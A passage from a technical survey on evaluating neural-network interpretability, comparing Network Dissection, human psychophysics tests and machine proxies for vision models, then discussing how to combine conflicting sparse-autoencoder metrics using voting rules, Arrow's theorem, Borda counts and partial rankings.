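Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained further for reasoning and medicine, so the problem isn't limited to Gemma. Their crosscoders still can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different situations. Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they captured, so neither crosscoder's latents fully explain what chat training changed.

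## Do people and automatic labelling rank vision models the same way?

Researchers also rank whole models by interpretability, mostly image models, because it is easy to show people the pictures that excite a unit. Automatic labelling matches each unit with concepts from a fixed list, while psychophysics experiments test whether people can predict what excites the unit.

People and automatic labelling seem to rank some well-known models differently. GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, ranks below VGG and ResNet by automatic labelling but first among 835 models on a score that imitates the human test. None of the studies behind these rankings compares them directly, so the evidence for a conflict comes from the few models that both approaches cover.

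### Matching units to a list of concepts

The best-known automatic method comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* (2017). It works on convolutional networks, in which a unit is one channel of a layer and produces a map of activations, one for each region of the image. The researchers assembled a collection of images with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then scored each unit in three steps:

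1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, and keep the region above the threshold.
3. Measure how well this region matches the labelled region for each concept.

The match is the intersection over union:

overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

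Both counts cover the whole image collection, except images with no labels of the relevant kind. Suppose people marked 400 pixels as "dog", the unit's region has 300 pixels, and 60 pixels are in both. Then 640 pixels are in at least one region, and the overlap is 60/640, or about 0.094.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best overlap is above 0.04. In this example, 27 shared pixels would be enough, so the unit could pass with less than a tenth of its region on dogs. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. They report that changing the cut-off changes the counts but not the order of the networks.

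With the 0.5% threshold, the method can detect almost no very common concepts. For example, every pixel in the collection has one of 11 colour names. If a colour covers 20% of all pixels, a unit that fires only on that colour can match at most 0.5% out of the 20%, an overlap of 0.025. A colour that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels cannot have a detector.

For the last convolutional layer, the ranking was ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and then AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than those trained to recognise objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that depth helps, but width matters too. When they tripled the last layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, many more concepts got a detector, although the network classified images about as well as before. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added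 few new concepts.

They also checked the labels with crowd workers, using an AlexNet trained on places. For each unit, the workers saw 15 images with the most activating patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. The check covered only units for which workers had already accepted a label written by a person. A second group of workers rated those human labels again.

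| Layer | Units in the check | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are most accurate in the last layer, which determines the ranking. They do badly in the first layer because the list of labels has too few colours and textures to describe what those units respond to. But the check covers only one network, so it can't show whether people would rank ResNet above GoogLeNet.

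Another experiment shows how much the score depends on measuring units one at a time. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A low count can therefore mean that a network spreads its concepts over many units rather than lacks them.

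### Testing whether people can predict a unit

In the psychophysics test, a participant sees nine images that excite a unit most and nine that excite it least, then picks which of two new images excites the unit. The score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%. The test doesn't need a list of concepts or any words.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this test on nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The models also differed in architecture and training data, which ranged from about a million labelled photos to 400 million images with captions. One was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. For each model, 30 people judged each of 84 units drawn at random from layers throughout the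 network. The study collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people, and 76,000 of the responses passed its quality checks.

All nine models scored about 80%, and most of the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The researchers conclude that none of size, data, architecture or training scheme made single units easier to interpret.

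This is good evidence against large improvements, but the study could have missed small ones. Zimmermann and colleagues planned it to detect gaps of about 10 percentage points. In their pilot, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, so an average over 84 units has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Two models would need to differ by about 4.5 points for the study to distinguish them reliably, even before correcting for comparing many pairs.

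Training scheme did matter in one version of the test, which replaced the explanatory photos with synthetic images generated to excite the unit as strongly as possible. Scores dropped for every model tested this way, but the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images did significantly better than every other model except GoogLeNet.

The 80% also depends on showing people extreme cases. When the new images for two models came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, scores fell sharply. The units people understood best in the easy version were not always the ones they understood best in the harder one. Explanation scores for language models have the same weakness, because a description can fit the strongest examples and fail on weaker ones.

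### A machine that takes the test

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet alone with people would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and was tuned on human judgements. For each new image they compute

lean = average similarity to the most exciting images − average similarity to the least exciting ones

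and then

probability of the right choice = σ(c × (lean of the right image − lean of the wrong image))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The constant c is the only number fitted to human answers, using 5% of the units. If the right image has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, its lean is 0.3. If the wrong image has 0.4 and 0.5, its lean is −0.1. The difference is 0.4, so the probability of choosing the right image is above 0.5. A unit's machine score is the average of this probability over 20 such choices.

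Across the units that people had judged, the machine and human scores had a correlation of 0.80. Because human answers are noisy, even a perfect imitation would reach only about 0.82. The researchers also predicted which new units people would find easy or hard, picking the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 before collecting human data on them. As predicted, 236 new participants found the first group easier than random units and the second group harder.

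The agreement on whole models is even higher, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, but it is weaker evidence. It covers 14 experimental conditions, several of which are the same two models in different settings. If those settings are harder versions of the test, which lower human and machine scores together, they would raise the correlation without showing that the machine can rank different models. Two older similarity measures matched the human results for whole models about as well as DreamSim, but were clearly worse on individual units.

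An earlier attempt to imitate people's judgements was less successful. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used one of those older measures to predict people's choices for ResNet-50. It worked moderately well in the early layers, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 (chance is 0.5), and less well in later layers.

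Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the newer machine score to rank 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5 to −0.6.

### Where the rankings overlap

| | Network Dissection | Human test | Machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of GoogLeNet | Below ResNet and VGG | No newer model is easier to interpret | First of 835 |
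| More accurate models | More object detectors | No clear link, using photos | Lower scores |
| Layers | Last convolutional layer | Random layers | All but the first and last |
| Model's score | Number of distinct concepts | Average over units | Average over units |

Network Dissection and the machine score both cover GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152. Network Dissection ranks GoogLeNet last of the three and the machine score ranks it first, so at least two of the three pairs are reversed. Kendall's tau is therefore −0.33 or −1, depending on the order of the other two. Two unrelated rankings of three models would reverse at least two pairs half of the time, so this disagreement could easily be due to chance. GoogLeNet's first place among 835 models is harder to attribute to chance.

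The comparison with people is even weaker because GoogLeNet is the only network in both studies. Network Dissection used ResNet-152, while the human test used ResNet-50. The human results do not show that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, but any difference may be too small to measure.

Some of the disagreement could come from the choice of layers. In the 835 models, machine scores tended to rise with depth after the first fifth of the network, then fall in the last tenth. Ranking models by their last convolutional layer could therefore give a different order from ranking them by the whole network, even with the same metric. The weights also differ, because most of the 835 models come from a software library whose versions are often newer than those Bau and colleagues tested.

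The apparent conflict over accuracy has a similar problem. Bau and colleagues compared the number of object detectors in each network with how well its activations worked for recognising human actions. They found a positive link, but the networks form two clear clusters, those trained with labels and those trained without, and the link may mostly reflect the difference between the clusters.

Automatic scores can also disagree with each other, even when researchers have checked them against human judgements. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes measures of how clear and how mixed a unit's concepts look, and tests them with user studies. By these measures, vision transformers and the smaller, less accurate convolutional networks are usually less interpretable, whereas the machine score tends to favour less accurate models. The two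 studies cover different sets of models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a researcher could easily draw opposite conclusions from them.

### Counting good units or averaging all of them

There is also good reason to expect the rankings to differ. Network Dissection can only find concepts on its list. A unit that responds to a curved pattern without a common name does not count as interpretable, although people might recognise the pattern at once in new images. A network that learned many such patterns would score badly on Network Dissection but well on the human test.

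The way the scores are added up matters just as much. Suppose one layer has 2,000 units, of which 300 are clear and score 0.95 on the human test, while the rest score 0.55. Another layer has 250 units, and 150 of them are clear:

| Layer | Clear units | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 units | 300 | 0.61 |
| 250 units | 150 | 0.79 |

The wide layer has twice as many clear units, so someone who wants a model with many recognisable parts would choose it. The narrow layer has a much higher average, so it would suit someone who wants to understand a unit picked at random.

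This probably matters in real models. In the 835-model comparison, the best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, and most of the difference between models came from their worst units. Network Dissection leaves those units out, so its ranking depends on the best units instead. It also counts ten dog detectors as one concept, whereas an average includes all ten scores.

### Passing the test by elimination

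Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can get the human test right by working out what a unit does not respond to. If the images that excite the unit least all show corn and one of the two new images shows corn, the other must be the answer. This flaw could change how the test ranks models.

They tested this by replacing the nine most exciting images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

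In the 2023 study ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Measured from these new baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points ahead of chance and ViT-B/32 about 26, so the order reverses. Colin and colleagues take this as a warning about comparing raw scores between models, which seems right, but the new order isn't reliable either. Another reasonable correction divides each gain by the largest gain possible:

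- ResNet-50: (83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) = 0.575
- ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 0.569

By this calculation the two models are tied. The original 3-point gap was also too small to be reliable with 84 units per model.

The machine score probably has the same flaw, because its formula uses similarity to the least exciting images. Machine and human scores could match closely partly because people and the machine can each solve the test by elimination.

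Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests in which participants can't find the answer by ruling out a second image. In one, participants see where a latent fires on nine images and then click where they expect it to fire on a new one. A click at a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click at the peak scores 100. In the other, participants describe the latent in their own words. The researchers score how well the descriptions match the images (plausibility) and how similar different people's descriptions are (agreement).

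They applied the tests to SAE latents, not raw units, from six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photos. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, trained without class labels for use in many tasks. The results cover 377 participants.

| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Participants' confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
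| ViT-S (labels, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beats all four foundation models on the first three measures, which are strongly correlated with one another (0.80 to 0.84). Participants' confidence is a poor guide, since they felt most certain with DINOv2 but were worst at locating its latents and agreed least about what the latents meant.

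People and automatic labelling give similar results for models trained without class labels. Bau and colleagues found that AlexNets trained this way had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and Colin and colleagues found that people had more trouble interpreting latents from such models. Both results may partly come from the choice of concepts, which could favour models trained on labelled photos. Bau and colleagues' list is made of human categories, and Colin and colleagues tested the latents that mattered most for sorting photos into the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection.

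The advantage of ViT-B is more certain than the exact order of the models. The click score depends on a heat map that estimates where the latent fires. When the researchers used a different method to make the heat maps, ViT-S fell from second to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. For the plausibility score, the researchers used the same CLIP model they were ranking to judge how well descriptions fit the images. Six other judges gave similar results overall, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.94.

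Accuracy didn't clearly predict interpretability in either direction. Among the six models, the correlation between click score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which chance could easily produce with so few models. How concentrated a latent's activation was within an image predicted click scores much better, with a correlation of 0.91. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for a similar link among raw units in 2023 and found none.

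### The image model can matter more than the dictionary

Within a single image model, dictionaries show some of the patterns seen in language models. In one layer of ResNet-50, the raw units had an average machine score of 0.854. SAEs trained on that layer scored 0.892 at an L0 of 233 and 0.916 at an L0 of 99, so sparser dictionaries were again easier to interpret. Below an L0 of 99, the scores barely changed, peaking at 0.922 at an L0 of 41. In a GoogLeNet layer, Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones at the same sparsity, but their latents were no more interpretable.

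These patterns may not hold across models. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng (2026) trained 60 SAEs on five vision transformers ("backbones") of the same size and scored them on seven metrics. The choice of backbone explained over 60% of the variance on five of the metrics, and over 90% on three. For example, SAEs on a backbone trained to fill in hidden parts of images had latents with no more spatial structure than chance at any setting, while SAEs on the other four backbones clearly exceeded chance. The SAE settings mattered more than the backbone only for reconstruction error.

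A ranking of dictionaries from several image models can therefore be mostly a ranking of the image models. Also, when the image model explains over 90% of a metric's variance, 60 SAEs on five image models are closer to five data points than to 60.

Gohil and colleagues report that reconstruction error and downstream task preservation "substantially diverge" across backbones, with a Spearman correlation of −0.70. Lower error is better, so if a higher preservation score is better, as the name suggests, this correlation means that the two metrics mostly agree. It supports their conclusion only if a higher score means more damage, such as lost accuracy. Their abstract doesn't specify the direction. If the correlation was calculated from one average per backbone, two unrelated metrics would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 23% of the time.

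In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from a large user study so that their purity score for image models would match human perception. Gohil and colleagues found another conflict here, between purity and classification. Monosemanticity did not predict how well SAEs supported fine-grained classification. For example, a latent that fires consistently on birds can be very pure without helping to tell two kinds of sparrow apart.

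In Colin and colleagues' data, the models whose activations SAEs reconstructed better tended to have latents that people found harder to locate. The SAEs explained between 71% of the activations' variance, for the two models trained on labels, and 90%, for SigLIP. Ranking the six models by this figure and by click score gives a Spearman correlation of −0.77. With only six models, unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in ten. Reconstruction can't explain the whole pattern, because the SAEs for ViT-S and ViT-B reconstructed activations almost equally well but the two models' click scores differed by 5.7 points.

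## Can conflicting metrics be combined into one ranking?

Researchers can always combine several metrics into one ranking, but the order depends on choices that the scores don't determine, such as how much extra absorption to accept for better reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues avoid those choices in SAEBench by reporting eight scores and no total. They argue that some users want latents they can describe while others want accurate reconstruction, and that the metrics differ in scale and noise, so any weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs.

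The argument for combining the metrics into one score is that anyone who needs a dictionary has to pick one, and without a formula they weigh the metrics in their head, where nobody can check the weights. For example, Jin and colleagues evaluate C²R on separate scores for reconstruction, feature hierarchy, interpretability and disentanglement, so a reader choosing between C²R and Matryoshka has to decide how much each score matters. Counting wins, as in the finding that Matryoshka comes first on 5 of SAEBench's 8 metrics, is also a kind of total. It gives every metric the same weight and ignores second places and the size of the gaps.

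### Averages that depend on the other candidates

The obvious total is an average. Averaging raw scores gives the most influence to whichever metric varies most, so people often rescale each metric first, giving the worst candidate 0 and the best 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Take three dictionaries, A, B and C, and then add a useless fourth, D:

| Dictionary | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Average of rescaled scores, without D | Average of rescaled scores, with D |
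|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.875 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |

Adding D changes the winner from B to A, although A and B are unchanged. D widens the range of metric 2, which shrinks B's rescaled lead over A on that metric from 0.67 to 0.25, while A's lead on metric 1 stays at 0.50.

This could easily happen with SAEs, because comparisons often include a weak baseline such as ReLU. The half-random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues recommend training alongside every new design would have the same effect.

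Fixed reference points, which loss recovered and SCR already use, solve this problem because they don't depend on which dictionaries are compared. But they also act as weights. Suppose metric 1 is an accuracy, with reference points of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, and metric 2 runs from 0 to 1. A and B then tie at 0.70. If the researchers instead set metric 1's upper reference point to 0.95, as the best achievable accuracy, A leads by 0.74 to 0.73.

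### Letting the metrics vote

Another approach uses only the order in which each metric ranks the dictionaries, so differences in scale don't matter. It treats the metrics as voters and the dictionaries as candidates. The simplest rule compares dictionaries two at a time and ranks higher whichever one does better on more metrics.

Suppose three metrics order the dictionaries X, Y and Z like this:

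| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose dictionary X beats dictionary Y on metrics 1 and 3, Y beats dictionary Z on metrics 1 and 2, and Z beats X on metrics 2 and 3. Whichever dictionary you pick, another one beats it on two of the three metrics. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found cycles in majority voting on HELM, a benchmark suite that records language models' accuracy, speed and answer length. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. They found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, but only by searching through many combinations of models and metrics. Across all the combinations they tested, majority voting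 gave a coherent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random orderings.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't specific to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a rule for combining orderings might have to meet. With metrics as the voters, they are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of orderings that the metrics could produce.
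- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if A does better than B on every metric, A ranks above B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single metric whose strict preferences always decide the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** whether A ranks above B depends only on how the metrics order A and B, and not on where they place C.

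With two or more metrics and at least three dictionaries, no rule for combining the metrics' rankings meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition because it can produce cycles.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to the similar problem of how scientists should choose between theories when accuracy, simplicity and other virtues conflict. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that there are many reasonable ways to weight such criteria and no neutral way to pick one. Okasha points out that Arrow's result, if it applied to theory choice, would be worse, because no rule would be acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues' objection to arbitrary weights is close to Kuhn's argument.

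Arrow's conditions are less compelling for metrics than for voters, because ignoring a metric wrongs nobody. A researcher who cares only about editing facts could reasonably rank by RAVEL alone, which would make RAVEL a dictator in Arrow's sense.

The theorem also covers only rules that use orderings. Arrow excluded the strength of preferences because he thought it couldn't be meaningfully compared between people. Okasha favours the economist Amartya Sen's solution, which is to use more information than orderings contain. For SAEs, this means using the scores themselves, with fixed reference points that make them comparable. Averaging these scores never produces a cycle, and a dictionary's average doesn't change when another dictionary is added, but researchers have to defend their reference points and weights.

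### Borda counts

A Borda count gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. With four candidates, each metric gives 3 points to its best, 2 to the next, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Jin and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-2B, given earlier, show what can go wrong:

| Design | Absorption | Latents per letter | Prediction score | Points, all four designs | Points without C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
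| C²R | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 8 | – |
| OrtSAE | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd | 4 | 4 |
| Matryoshka | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 4 | 3 |
| BatchTopK | 4th | 4th | 2nd | 2 | 2 |

OrtSAE beats Matryoshka when C²R is left out of the ranking, but the two tie when it is included. This is because C²R falls between them on absorption, which adds a point to Matryoshka's lead on that metric.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, measured how often adding a system changes the order of the others on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests with 30 systems on its leaderboard. They started with two random systems, added the rest one at a time, and counted the changes. Over 50 repetitions, the order changed an average of about 8 times under Borda and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which scores each system by its majority wins minus its majority losses. The order never changed when systems were ranked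 by a plain average of raw scores. Copeland was more stable than Borda but produced more ties, 6 compared with none.

The ranking also depended heavily on the rule used to combine the scores. The human baseline on GLUE rose by up to 13 places when the researchers replaced the average with other rules.

### Orderings that fit together

Arrow's theorem assumes that a ranking rule must handle every possible combination of orderings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns under which majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions. For the first two, the number of metrics must also be odd.

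Orderings are single-peaked if you can arrange the candidates in a line so that each metric's scores peak at one point and fall steadily on either side. In the encyclopedia's example, three bears share a pot of porridge. One wants it hot, one wants it cold, and the third wants it warm but prefers hot to cold. When orderings are single-peaked, majority voting gives a coherent ranking, and the winner is the middle voter's first choice, which here is warm porridge.

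Among SAEs of one design trained at different L0 values, explanation scores tend to be best at low L0, loss recovered is best at high L0, and sparse probing is best in between. If the scores rise and fall smoothly with L0, a vote among these three metrics would pick a middle value, much like the compromise of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues suggest.

But the winner depends on which metrics are included. If absorption, RAVEL, TPP and SCR are added, four of the seven metrics improve as L0 rises. When the metrics are ordered by the L0 at which each scores best, the middle one is then among those four, so the winning L0 could be several hundred.

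In the group-separable pattern, any set of candidates can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. This is likely when some dictionaries are worse on everything. The third pattern is near-agreement, in which any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of candidates. It is plausible for several versions of the same test, but not for reconstruction and absorption.

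All three are easy to check for a handful of candidates. With seven SAE designs, a computer can try all 5,040 possible lines to see whether the orderings are single-peaked, although trying every line is hopeless for 200 dictionaries. Gordienko and colleagues recommend the following steps if none of the patterns holds:

1. Run the majority vote anyway, and use the ranking if it has no cycles.
2. If it has cycles, check whether one candidate still beats every other.
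3. If none does, report the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, and choose within the group by what the application needs.

Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection for machine learning, only 4 matched one of the patterns, but 40 gave a coherent ranking. Another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set.

The four designs in the table above match none of the three patterns either, yet the vote ranks them coherently, with C²R first, then OrtSAE, Matryoshka and BatchTopK. This ranking is fragile because C²R beats Matryoshka on only two of the three metrics, and on one of those, the number of latents per letter, they differ by less than one latent across the alphabet. Without that metric, the two designs tie.

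Gordienko and colleagues suggest testing this kind of fragility by resampling. When they resampled HELM's questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87% of samples on average, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 76%. For SAEs, it would make sense to repeat the vote with dictionaries from different training seeds.

### Counting the same thing twice

Averages and votes give extra influence to a property that several metrics measure. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026), which ranks classifiers of cervical cell images, averages eight rescaled metrics with equal weights to avoid favouring accuracy over reliability. But three of the eight measure classification and five measure reliability or loss, so reliability and loss get 62.5% of the weight.

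The problem could be worse with SAEBench, because most of its tests produce scores at several settings. The 34 scores in Chanin's comparison of Matryoshka variants include seven settings each of SCR and TPP. Averaging all 34 equally would give these two tests 41% of the weight and the explanation score 3%, even though Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP.

Rofin and colleagues offer two remedies. One divides a fixed weight among the metrics in each group, and the other ranks the candidates within each group and then combines the groups' rankings. Weighting by group lowers Matryoshka's share of the total on SAEBench, which sorts its eight metrics into four groups. Matryoshka's five wins are 62.5% of the total if all eight metrics count equally. If each group counts equally, its two wins in concept detection are worth 25% and its three wins out of four in disentanglement are worth 18.75%,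 about 44% in total. Matryoshka is probably still ahead of any other single design, but it no longer has a majority.

SAEBench's metric groups are open to question. Zhang and Wang found that RAVEL and loss recovered ranked 246 SAEs almost identically, even though SAEBench assigns them to different groups. Grouping metrics by correlation would put these two together, but the groups could change if all the dictionaries had a similar L0.

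### Weighting by reliability

A noisy metric should probably count for less, but weighting metrics by reliability favors whatever can be measured most precisely, which may not be what users want. For his four deliberately different SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between the dictionaries' scores by the random variation within each training run. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, about 6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for the explanation score. Weights proportional to these ratios would give squared error nearly two thirds of the total, so the combined ranking would mostly repeat the reconstruction ranking.

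Reliability works better as a requirement for including a metric. Researchers can drop any metric that can't distinguish the candidates being compared, then weight the rest by how much they matter for the task.

### Choosing fewer metrics

Scoring dictionaries can take more compute than training them. Chanin's 16 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B took about 84 GPU-hours to train, while scoring their checkpoints took 500 to 650. A small set of metrics that gave nearly the same results as the full set would therefore be useful.

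*Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways for a subset of metrics to be representative. One is positional representation, in which researchers choose a group size g. For every r, a candidate that is in the top r places on at least g metrics in the full set must be in the top r on at least one metric in the subset. If it is there on at least 2g metrics, it must be there on at least two in the subset, and so on. With 100 metrics and g = 10, a candidate that comes first on 23 metrics must come first on at least two of the chosen ones.

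This stops a subset from hiding a candidate's strengths, but the subset can still exaggerate them. Positional proportionality prevents both. It requires the share of metrics that place a candidate in the top r to be the same in the subset as in the full set, within a chosen error. A Borda count on the subset then approximates the Borda count on all the metrics.

Finding the smallest such subset is computationally hard in general, though Procaccia and colleagues give a fast method for positional representation that comes reasonably close. For proportionality, the number of metrics needed in the worst case grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error can require four times as many. Selecting a subset therefore works better for benchmarks with hundreds of metrics than for SAEBench, which has eight.

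A representative subset also has the faults of the full set. With Chanin's 34 scores and g = 7, a design that came first on all 14 settings of SCR and TPP would have to come first on at least two of the chosen metrics. Procaccia and colleagues also have a version that guarantees places for particular groups of metrics, which would help include the explanation score, but someone still has to remove the bad metrics first.

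### Leaving some pairs unranked

The remaining option is to leave a pair unranked when the metrics conflict. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) does this for methods of training neural networks, ranking one above another only if the first is better on at least one metric and worse on none.

They then collect one partial ranking from each test problem and measure how typical each ranking is of the whole collection. The most unusual ranking among eight problems came from training an older kind of network on *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimiser outperformed two improved versions of it. SAE researchers could do the same with one partial ranking for each layer and model, which would show whether layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which many SAE comparisons use, is typical.

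This rule ranks only two of the six pairs among Jin and colleagues' four designs. C²R is better than OrtSAE and BatchTopK on all three metrics, while Matryoshka is unranked against every other design. No design beats C²R or Matryoshka under this rule, so these two form the non-dominated set. The set doesn't depend on how the metrics are weighted, because any average that gives each metric some weight would put C²R above OrtSAE and BatchTopK. Dropping the doubtful count of latents per letter leaves the set unchanged.

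Adding an exact copy of a metric does no harm here because it doesn't change which pairs of dictionaries conflict. Adding noisy metrics does, because a single chance error in a score can keep a bad dictionary in the set. If two dictionaries were equally good and eight metrics varied independently, one of the two would lead on all eight less than 1% of the time. With enough noisy metrics, almost no dictionary would be dominated, and the set would be useless for choosing.

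The most practical approach is therefore to choose a few metrics based on the intended use. Someone who wants to change single facts in a model should look mainly at RAVEL, and someone who wants to browse a model's concepts should look mainly at explanation scores. They can then average the results over several training runs and report the non-dominated set on that metric and one or two others that matter for the task.

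To choose within the set, researchers can fix a minimum for the secondary metrics and take the dictionary that scores best on the main one. In Jin and colleagues' results, if the goal is low absorption and the prediction score must be at least 0.955, the best choice is Matryoshka. If the minimum is 0.960, Matryoshka falls just short and the best choice is C²R. Fixing the minimum still requires a judgement about how much damage to the model's predictions the task can tolerate, so researchers should do it before they see the scores.

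## Is interpretability one quantity?

Choosing metrics to suit a task makes sense if a dictionary can be good for one purpose and bad for another. But if some dictionaries are better than others for every purpose, researchers should measure that general quality as precisely as they can and use the same ranking for everything. Papers rarely state which they assume, but the two assumptions predict different patterns of agreement between metrics.

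### Three views

The simplest view is that every metric is a noisy measurement of one quality, which is how many of the model's features a dictionary has found. A dictionary that has found them should reconstruct activations with few latents, its latents should be easy to describe, and editing one latent should change only one thing. Every pair of metrics should then correlate positively, and the correlation should approach 1 as researchers remove the noise. The best support comes from the small language model with known neurons, where dictionaries that reconstructed better nearly always matched the true directions better.

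Another view is that the word "interpretability" covers several qualities. Mencattini and colleagues want an explanation to be faithful, short and made of pure concepts, and control over the model's behaviour could be a fourth quality. They compare the problem to image compression, where Blau and Michaeli showed that a small file can be close to the original by the usual error measure and still look bad to people. If this view is right, metrics of the same quality should agree well, while metrics of different qualities could have any correlation, including a negative one. Removing noise would make each correlation stable, but the stable value might be far from 1.

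Interpretability may also exist only relative to a person and a purpose. Zachary Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people use the word for several different ideas and should say which one they mean. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human can understand, so a score means little until someone specifies the human. They distinguish tests with real users on real tasks, tests with people on simplified tasks, and proxies that involve no people. SAEBench's metrics all belong to the last group. On this view, two metrics have no fixed correlation, because the ranking of dictionaries changes with the user and the task.

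Even a single neuron's score can depend on such choices. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata describes a neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on steam engines or stories about other voyages. Whether it responds to one thing or several depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, but treats any single "cleanliness" score as a rough guide that nobody should optimise directly.

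Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested finding out how many qualities interpretability involves by scoring many methods on many real tasks and looking for a few underlying factors that explain the scores. SAEBench is a small version of this, with proxies in place of real tasks.

### How much disagreement can noise explain?

A metric's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores, across the dictionaries under comparison, that comes from real differences between them. If two metrics have independent errors, then

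observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2)

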